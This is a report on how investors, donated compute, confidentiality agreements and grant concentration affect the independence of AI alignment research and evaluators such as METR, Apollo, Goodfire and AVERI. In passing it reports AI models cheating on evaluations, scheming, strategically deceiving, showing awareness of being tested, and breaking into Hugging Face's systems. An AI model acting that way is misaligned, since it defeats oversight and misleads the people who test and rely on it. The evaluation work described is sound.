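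The argument over sales began on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, when TheManxLoiner asked in *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* whether Goodfire's $150 million funding round was a big deal. A critic replied that Goodfire's whole value to investors lay in measuring misalignment and then training models against that measurement. The critic assumed that frontier AI companies would be the main customers, because most of the money in AI goes into training their models.

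McGrath replied that frontier companies would be "terrible customers". He argued that there are only a few of them and any of them would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. A company paying that much would have every reason to develop the technique itself and cut Goodfire out. He also confirmed that training on internal signals was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits. The critic was partly persuaded, but pointed out that a frontier company could buy Goodfire.

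Goodfire's finances leave room to suspect that it sells to frontier AI companies. Balsam said its contracts start at seven figures and that its customers include life science firms, banks and governments. If investors value the company at ten times its yearly revenue, a $1.25 billion valuation requires $125 million a year, or 125 contracts of $1 million. Goodfire could reach that without frontier companies, but selling to them would make it much easier. McGrath declined to rule them out as customers because he wanted to be able to sell them monitoring tools, which he considers almost certainly harmless, and to get a good alignment technique into use if Goodfire found one. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors.

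Goodfire has some commercial reasons to be careful. Balsam noted that the company sells monitors for models in use, so a training method that made models unreadable would destroy one of its products. This incentive is weaker for problems that no customer pays to monitor, probably including hidden long-term goals.

The critic also complained that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath didn't dispute this but said the agreements were no longer part of the standard paperwork. The critic agreed that somebody should study how training affects internal signals, but didn't think a company with these commercial incentives was the best place for that work. Non-disparagement agreements threaten research independence more directly than a sales target does, because they could stop the people who know most from reporting that sales had distorted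 the science.

Goodfire has continued to do basic research since the February round. In October 2026 one of its researchers, Nick Cammarata, published an essay on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found a single main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, whereas in 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this gives a complete picture of what a neuron does. Whether or not the method works on larger models, the essay does not look like a sales pitch, although discoveries like this also help a research company recruit.

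### Investors who wait

Some investors don't expect products for years. Conjecture, the London start-up that raised money for alignment research in 2022, worked on an architecture called Cognitive Emulation. According to Singh, it was meant to limit what AI systems can do and make them reason in ways people can follow and control. Investors were thus willing to back a company that aimed to limit AI. How they influenced it afterwards is not public, so we can't tell much from its case about whether investors change what is researched.

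Safe Superintelligence reached a reported valuation of $32 billion, and a $5 billion investment from the chipmaker Nvidia brought its total funding to about $8 billion. The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Because it has no customers for any lesser product, it has little reason to pursue sales or change its research to suit current buyers.

But the investors' $8 billion would lose most of its value if the company's researchers concluded that nobody could build a superintelligence safely in the foreseeable future. Patient investors may let researchers choose their methods while giving them a large financial interest in concluding that the project should continue. The founder shares that interest, and presumably believed in the project before anyone invested.

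The Economist's count of new research companies suggests that investors are often this patient about sales. At most about ten of the 29 companies had released a commercial product, while slightly more than half had published code. But the companies had many different aims, and much of the published code consists of research demonstrations, which a company can release while withholding unwelcome findings.

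### What legal protections can stop

Apollo, Luthien, Goodfire and Anthropic are all public benefit corporations. In Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, directors of such companies have a duty to weigh a public purpose. This makes it harder for a shareholder to sue them for turning down a profitable contract, but it doesn't oblige them to turn it down. People the company might harm can't sue to enforce the duty. Only shareholders can, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. The board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can also end the company's public benefit status.

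Gad Weiss of New York University argues in an article for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, that the status adds little protection even against lawsuits. Courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, and directors can usually justify safety spending as good for the company in the long run.

Mission seats and special shares deal with formal control, meaning who can vote and appoint directors. Weiss's main objection is that investors also have a great deal of informal control. A start-up that will run out of money in nine months has to care what investors think, whoever sits on its board. Suppliers of computing power and indispensable employees have the same kind of influence. He adds that independent directors may know too little about a product to recognise a safety problem, even when they have no financial reason to ignore it.

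A director responsible for protecting a company's mission can keep it from quietly changing direction, because the board must discuss the change in front of someone who will object. Founders with extra votes can block a sale or refuse to replace the chief executive. But neither the director nor the founders can make anyone invest in the next round. For an alignment company that depends on venture money, an investor's refusal to pay for unprofitable research may matter more than any vote.

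### OpenAI

Critics of investors often cite OpenAI. Its original nonprofit controlled the company and capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) notes that the size of the cap was not transparent. In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

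The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had complete legal control when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board reversed its decision, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School concludes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), an article about his paper with Idan Reiter, that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". The pressure on the board came from employees who could go to work for an investor, rather than from investors' votes.

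In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation free of its nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, rejected the plan. Under the October 2025 settlement, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can delay or stop the release of a model. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer describes the outcome as a real loss for the public, but much better than the original plan.

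The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the settlement, reports the committee chair's testimony that the committee formally asked twice for models to be delayed, and that its requests for information delayed others. But as of September 2026, the campaign could identify no staff dedicated to the committee, and nearly every director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems after the company had failed to run one of its main monitoring tools on the tests involved. The committee's role in the decisions that led to this is not public.

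OpenAI's history is good evidence that a mission needs protection from the company's need for money. Fried similarly argues that OpenAI's structure came from adapting its original nonprofit form whenever it needed funds, and that nobody designed it as the best arrangement. This history is weaker evidence about alignment start-ups, which need only a tiny fraction of the money.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders could choose the company's structure from the start, and supporters of mission-driven companies often cite that structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The lawyers who helped design the trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They explained that a large enough majority of stockholders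 could override the trustees, and that the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful.

Fried thinks this override makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them won't push too far. A critic could argue that the same override makes the trust weakest when it matters most, because investors could overrule a safety decision costly enough to unite them.

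The structure changed when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters and all public investors together 49.9%. The trust still elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and says the trustees are good at governance but are not a body for AI safety.

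Outside shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic's research. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company's strategic partners hold shares with no general voting rights. But Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Zvi's estimate, so it needs enormous revenue no matter who holds the votes. Weiss thinks special shares can't remove this kind of pressure.

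So far Anthropic has been willing to lose some revenue. About two weeks after the listing, it was delaying its next model. This suggests that shareholders don't always get their way quickly, though the delay is only weeks long. Zvi also reports that the company won't slow down by itself over the longer term, because it thinks doing so is useless unless its competitors slow down too. Critics see that position as the result of taking investors' money, but it also matches what the founders have argued since the beginning, that safety-minded people should be at the frontier if others are going to be there anyway.

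### Pressure from investors or beliefs of founders

In all these cases, it is hard to tell whether investors pushed a company toward more commercial research or the founders already wanted it and found investors who agreed. Goodfire's history suggests the founders already wanted it. Eric Ho was publishing ideas for profitable alignment companies in 2023, before Goodfire existed. Contrary Research, a venture firm's research arm, reports that McGrath left Google in 2024 wanting to make interpretability useful. Ho used the phrase "intentional design" in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, written about seven months before the $150 million round. The money let Goodfire do more of the work its founders already wanted to do.

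Investors can shape the field without changing any founder's mind, because they choose which founders to fund. Each funded founder then works on what they believe in, so a study of only those companies would find no pressure from investors. Grantmakers also influence research this way, but with different preferences.

Technical change makes the comparison even harder. Apollo began building monitors for coding agents just as businesses started to use such agents widely. A grant-funded Apollo might well have done the same, since the agents created a new risk as well as a new market. To know what the investors changed, one would need to compare Apollo with a similar group that stayed on grants over the same period, and the two groups' founders would probably still have different goals.

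There are also very few cases. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever given the guardians of a mission power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors tried to end sales in Israeli settlements, but its owner, Unilever, gave the local licensee permanent rights to continue. Weiss thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample for general conclusions. Among the alignment start-ups, Apollo and Luthien converted less than a year ago and haven't publicly had to choose between their mission and a large sum of money.

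The companies are also a self-selected sample. Researchers who feared investors stayed in nonprofits, and those who converted were already confident that their work could sell. Enough investors were interested in Apollo that it could choose its backers, and it kept receiving grants. A less sought-after group that took money from whoever offered it would be a harsher test of whether investors change research, but it would have less reason to publish its board arrangements or explain why its research had changed.

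## Whether free compute compromises independence

Unlike an investor, a company that donates compute gets no shares, board seat or vote. But it can end the donation when it likes, and if it is donating access to its own unreleased models, nobody else can provide that. This matters most for evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, because they study the products of the companies that supply them.

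### Where evaluators draw the line

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its funding comes from other donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. But METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

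In 2025 METR was still willing to take donations from employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. It admitted that it was not immune from conflicting incentives, and gave both these donations and free model access as examples. It has since ruled out the donations but still accepts free model access.

METR says it refuses company money because independent funding lets it follow the most promising research directions and helps keep its work accurate. The same reasoning could count against accepting free tokens, but tokens can't pay salaries. If OpenAI stopped funding an evaluator's payroll, the evaluator would have to lay people off, whereas if OpenAI stopped providing tokens, it would run fewer experiments or buy the tokens itself.

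Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, drew a similar line when he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes its founding idea as "AI companies shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework." AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Brundage is most confident that an evaluator should have an explicit policy. Without one, he warns, it may drift towards taking money from the companies it audits and lowering its standards, and he cites financial auditing as a cautionary example.

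Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to become an established industry in which evaluators earn a proper fee. It turns down fees that depend on the outcome, and any separate grant or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

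A fee can be safer than a gift, since a company must pay a contracted fee whatever the findings but can usually stop giving free tokens without breaking a promise. But Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that small assessors can come to depend on regular contracts from a single AI company.

Epoch AI takes both grants and fees. Its *Funders* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations it has worked with, and also lists donors who gave $70,000 or more. Before it takes on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise AI companies. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI gives the same reason for charging. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives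 it a financial interest in the industry that no rule about tokens would cover.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that build it, has the strictest policy. Since mid-2022 it has refused all corporate funding, including from the technology industry it aims "to hold accountable" (its website, quoted by Longterm Wiki). AI Now gives up less under this policy than METR would, because researchers need access to a company's unreleased models to measure what they do, but not to criticise its lobbying.

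### What a donor can take away

A donor has less influence over researchers who can easily replace the donation. Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of $5 million uses $500,000 worth of free tokens a year to grade the results of its experiments. If the donor stopped, the nonprofit could switch to a competitor's model, download an open-weight one or ask a grantmaker for the money. Coefficient Giving made Epoch AI a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, so a grant is a realistic option for a well-regarded group. At most, losing the donation would cost the nonprofit a tenth of its budget. Cloud credits give a donor even less influence, because GPUs are much the same from one provider to another and the provider often has no stake in the findings.

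Only the developer of an unreleased model can provide access to it. An evaluator that paid full price for every token would be just as dependent on the developer, which could still refuse to sell. A rule against free tokens would therefore remove only the smaller source of influence.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He blamed this for the short testing windows and limited access. The testers in the article did not describe a company cutting anyone off over a bad result. That could mean that companies tolerate criticism, or that evaluators avoid provoking them.

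A developer can also limit what evaluators find without refusing access or knowing which tests they cut. Axios reported that researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, and that the company caps their use of it. Suppose a thorough evaluation needs 2 billion tokens and the shared connection allows a million tokens a minute. One tester could finish in about 33 hours, but if four testers split the allowance, each would need five and a half days. If they had only five days, each would have to cut something, perhaps the repeated runs that show whether a result was luck, or the longest tasks, which are often the most informative.

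Free tokens don't cover all the costs of testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked it to build a harder test of models' hacking skills. He said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. An evaluator that relied on that company's support would find it harder to insist on the expensive method.

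### Who approves the findings

Most evaluators of unreleased models sign a confidentiality agreement, whether or not they take money. OpenAI published parts of its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company offers every outside assessor payment, API credits or both, and never makes them conditional on a particular result. Some assessors decline the offer but still have to accept the limits on publication.

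Under the contract excerpts, testers may publish their work for research or education if it isn't commercial, doesn't disclose confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the tester creates or discovers by using the models. A tester who found a serious problem in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's permission to describe it. Once the model is public, the excerpts exempt results from the released version.

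OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for trade secrets is a fairly narrow task, but checking for accuracy leaves more room for argument, because a company could call an evaluator's interpretation inaccurate when the two only disagree about what a result means.

METR has described two of these reviews in detail. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before release. OpenAI had trained a version for harmful tasks to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI accepted only suggestions for better testing of catastrophic risks, and only if it could carry them out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

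One of METR's six urgent recommendations was that OpenAI give clear criteria for classifying a model as highly dangerous, and METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed it. To show how OpenAI had responded, METR originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft in its report. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, and readers could still see the criticism but not some of the evidence for it.

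The second review, in June 2026, concerned GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR concluded that it had no reliable measurement.

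OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. It also warned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

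OpenAI let METR publish an embarrassing finding, which is good evidence that the company didn't use its review to suppress criticism in this case. But readers never see the findings a company blocks, so published criticism can't show how often that happens. METR partly addressed this by stating that OpenAI had changed nothing important, an assurance readers wouldn't have if an evaluator didn't disclose its reviews.

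Confidentiality also limits criticism inside an evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, and companies may not share much without this protection. But few colleagues can then challenge a judgement that is too generous to the company.

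Companies may also want time to fix a problem before an evaluator reveals it. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, allow for such delays and for requests to redact reports. Sometimes a delay protects the public. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI models, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that criminals could exploit and that have a specific fix. It puts behavioural flaws, which make up most of what Transluce finds, in a separate category. The distinction is useful because publishing a way past a model's safeguards can help an attacker, while publishing evidence that a model misleads its users mostly helps the users.

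### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

Evaluators' access to AI companies became a more public issue after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

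The financial arrangements differ. Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI is covering compute and providing devices and workspace. METR doesn't accept compensation for any of its risk assessments, while Apollo's usual policy is to charge. Goodfire sells the kind of analysis it will do at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

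Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares Goodfire's role to contract work. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values staying separate. But a company that might later buy its assessor has a kind of influence over it that free tokens can't provide.

The four agreements limit the assessors in other ways:

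- OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and decides whether to grant any extra access they request. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

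Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine.

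OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these assessments over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some terms do protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Transluce will send its unredacted report to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit and publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

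That list of refusals may be the most useful of these protections. When a refusal will appear in the report, the company has to consider how it will look, because readers will learn that the evaluator had a question it couldn't answer. The safety committee is a weaker check because the nonprofit's board overlaps heavily with the company's.

These critics objected to OpenAI's control over the scope of the work, the people involved and what they can publish. None objected to OpenAI paying for Transluce's compute, and Transluce would have faced all the same limits if it had paid for its own.

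### Which models and questions get studied

Free tokens work only on the donor's models, so they make those models cheaper to study than others. Evaluators can study unreleased models only when companies choose to share them. Both effects are visible in evaluators' published work.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports on models since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. It wrote the other three without any company's involvement, about Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. The list doesn't include METR's joint risk assessments, which have involved other American companies.

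Apollo's record is even more concentrated. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for the system cards that developers publish with new models, of which 12 cover OpenAI models, three cover Anthropic's and one covers Meta's. This is partly because OpenAI releases many models. But if Apollo's fees follow a similar pattern, OpenAI is by far its largest customer for this work.

Apollo's findings have been unflattering despite this concentration. It reported that OpenAI's o1 used scheming as a strategy in some tests, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before, and that Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest awareness of being tested that it had seen. In February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. If Apollo had been trying to please its customers, it would probably have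 said something reassuring.

A larger effect may be that the companies that share most receive the most scrutiny. If a company gives evaluators early access, the public learns about its models' deception and cheating. A company that refuses may look better only because nobody has tested its models as carefully. Over time, this could discourage companies from sharing, unless governments or customers hold refusal against them.

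Access also affects which questions researchers ask about a model. In August, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones reports that they spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although they considered those agents much less reliable than human researchers. They were grant-funded and could write about an unwelcome subject, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded one of the most important questions, how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, acknowledged that training had reinforced the complex cheating it found.

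Apollo had argued in July that outsiders should examine training itself. It expects that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the model is finished. Evaluators usually test the finished model. Apollo proposes three levels of access: intermediate versions of the model, the training data and reward signals that shape it, and the company's records of how it responded to warning signs. Each level would give evaluators more information and make them more dependent on the developer's cooperation.

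Apollo also explains why selling this service would be hard. A developer already looks for the training problems that make its models less useful, and its own engineers are best placed to fix them. Outsiders add most where the developer has least reason to look. An evaluator that chose its questions based on a developer's requests would therefore tend to miss these cases, even if the developer never interfered with the results.

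Access can make critical research possible, though. A July 2026 paper from Apollo used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its developers another. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. OpenAI had never released the intermediate versions, so it had to supply them. Its November agreements with Apollo and METR also include access to versions from partway through training, so Apollo's argument may have influenced what OpenAI was willing to share.

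### What studies of sponsorship found

Researchers have studied the effects of company money for much longer in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked, so if 60 of every 100 unsponsored studies reported that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

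The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues inferred that industry bias exists and that the standard checks don't explain it. A sponsor can get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by choosing the question, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's.

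These figures don't transfer directly to donated compute. A drug company that sponsors a trial often designs it, holds the data and hopes to sell the drug. A cloud provider that gives away GPU time usually has no such control, and the findings seldom affect its sales. An AI company that gives free tokens for research on another company's models also has little to gain from a particular result. The comparison is closest when a developer gives an evaluator access to its own unreleased model, agrees the scope and reviews the report. The closest medical parallel to donated compute would be a trial in which a company supplied only the drug, and the headline figures don't separate out those trials.

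The difference may also overstate the effect of sponsorship on medical results, because companies choose which drugs to test and may sponsor trials of the ones most likely to work. AI evaluators have a similar problem, since a developer that expects bad results might not invite an evaluation.

The most applicable lesson is that the ordinary signs of good research didn't reveal the bias. A reader can check an evaluator's code and statistics and find nothing wrong, because the company influenced the work earlier, when it agreed with the evaluator on what to test.

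The evidence on agenda-setting is more direct. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly from health research. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and other research, and showed that companies tend to favour questions about products and activities they can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which showed how some industries had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. Alignment research is vulnerable to the first of these effects, because API credits help most with questions that researchers can answer by prompting a commercial model, and least with theory.

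Studies of AI research have mostly measured its ties to companies. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined 78,187 papers on language technology and found that the presence of industry among their authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. It also found that a few companies accounted for most of the industry's papers and funded academics through grants and internships. These findings show how much opportunity companies have to influence the field, but not whether the papers favored those companies.

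Nobody appears to have compared the findings of AI evaluators that use a company's free tokens with those of evaluators that don't. METR's list is too short for such a comparison, and the models on it differ too much. A better test would be for one group to evaluate a model before release with the company's help and another to repeat the work after release, when it could buy access without the company's approval. If the first group's results were consistently more favourable, the arrangement would probably be the cause, though the company might also have changed the model in between.

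### Keeping the access and limiting the influence

Grantmakers could pay for the tokens that researchers use on released models, but audits of unreleased models need another arrangement. Brundage has suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund for audits, or that auditees "can pay but not select" their auditors. The Alignment Project funds research in a similar way, with OpenAI's donation paying for projects that others had reviewed. An evaluator that received tokens from such a fund would have less reason to please any one company.

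Technical arrangements can remove some of a developer's control over how its models are tested. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that Google couldn't see. AVERI encrypted its questions and Google encrypted the model's parameters. After both sides had approved the code, a protected part of a Google Cloud machine ran the model on the questions. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This stops a developer from training a model on the test questions, which it could do if it received them through an ordinary API.

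The pilot had gaps because some of Google's code remained hidden from AVERI and Google's own services helped verify the machine's security. AVERI took no compensation, but it gave its results to Google confidentially, and no safety score for the model became public. Hiding the questions from a company does not reduce its control over whether the results are published.

A law could make auditors' access depend less on developers' goodwill. Illinois passed one in July 2026 that, from January 2028, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance each year and publish summaries. Those developers will then be unable to avoid scrutiny by refusing every auditor. But they will still commission the audits themselves, a power that Brundage's proposal would take away, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again will have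 a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

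## Whether grant funding is itself independent

Researchers who turn down investment and donated compute from AI companies usually rely on grants. The case for grants assumes that these researchers are free to reach conclusions their funders dislike. That assumption is more plausible if they have several funders to choose from and none of them gains or loses from the findings.

### How much comes from one grantmaker

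The best current estimate of how concentrated grant funding is comes from the 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of 11 grantmakers in the field. Its figures add up to about $554 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $400 million (72%), and about $1.78 billion for 2026, of which Coefficient is expected to give $1 billion (56%). These numbers are rough. They cover AI safety as a whole, since no total for alignment research alone appears to exist, and they count some money twice because one funder gives to another. They also leave out government programmes, but adding the whole £27 million of the Alignment Project to the 2025 total would lower Coefficient's share only to about 68%.

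The fall in Coefficient's share from 72% to 56% makes the field look more diverse than it is. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors, gave nothing in 2025 and accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be 65%. Researchers who study OpenAI's models can hardly treat the foundation as a neutral alternative. Other new grantmakers have established donors. Lightcone Commons, which launched in 2026, got its first money from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, among others.

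Some organisations depend on Coefficient even more than the field does. The larger donations that Epoch AI lists since 2022 total about $50.1 million, excluding one gift of undisclosed size. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that, almost 96%, and more than half of the rest came from Tallinn, either personally or through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch AI also earns fees from clients, in amounts not given in the list, but its other donors would fall far short of replacing Coefficient at their current level of giving. In October 2026, Coefficient gave it $22.7 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $451,000.

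A researcher who depends on one grantmaker might fail to persuade one investigator there but succeed with another. Coefficient Giving has 70 AI safety staff, according to the bulletin, and says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who worked on it. But this rule also means that two people can decide whether a group survives, and all the investigators work for the same employer and probably share much of its outlook.

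### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, AI safety researchers had a second very large grantmaker. The FTX cryptocurrency exchange launched the Future Fund that February. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that FTX planned to spend $1 billion through the fund at $100 million a year. By August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, or more than $5 million a month. In November the fund's staff resigned over possible deception at the exchange, FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the grants stopped.

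Grantees also worried about money they had already received. A bankrupt company's creditors can reclaim some payments it made shortly before it failed, and many grantees had to return what the fund paid them after 11 August. According to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, people at AI safety groups feared these "clawbacks" but would discuss them only anonymously. Some grantees set money aside so they could return it.

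Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply to it instead. The call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, required little new writing, and applicants could attach the proposals they had sent to the fund. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within six weeks. But it made no guarantees, judged these proposals by its usual standard, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. When a commenter suggested that it insure grantees against clawbacks, a staff member said Open Philanthropy didn't expect to.

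Open Philanthropy was also raising its standard for grants. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it explained that its spending and the number of people working on these problems had both been growing, and that it expected both to keep growing. When the FTX fund collapsed, grantees therefore lost one source of money while the largest remaining grantmaker became more selective, just as more people needed its grants. Even a nonprofit that had split its budget evenly between the two would have lost half of it and then faced a tougher renewal for the other half.

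Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in grants to support the career transitions of people who had lost Future Fund money. It listed its grants to affected organisations among its other grants, so no single figure shows how many of those organisations found replacement funding.

### Grants that depend on share prices

Much of the next wave of grants will come from shares in the companies that alignment researchers study. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger's figure is based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets if both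 listed on the stock market. He assumes that donors spend about 10% of such assets a year.

The spending rate is the least certain part of the estimate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion with Berger, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, $370 billion would yield less than $6 billion a year. Reich said the estimate could also be too low, since donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to spend quickly. Berger thought 10% was reasonable. His main caveat was that everything depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies.

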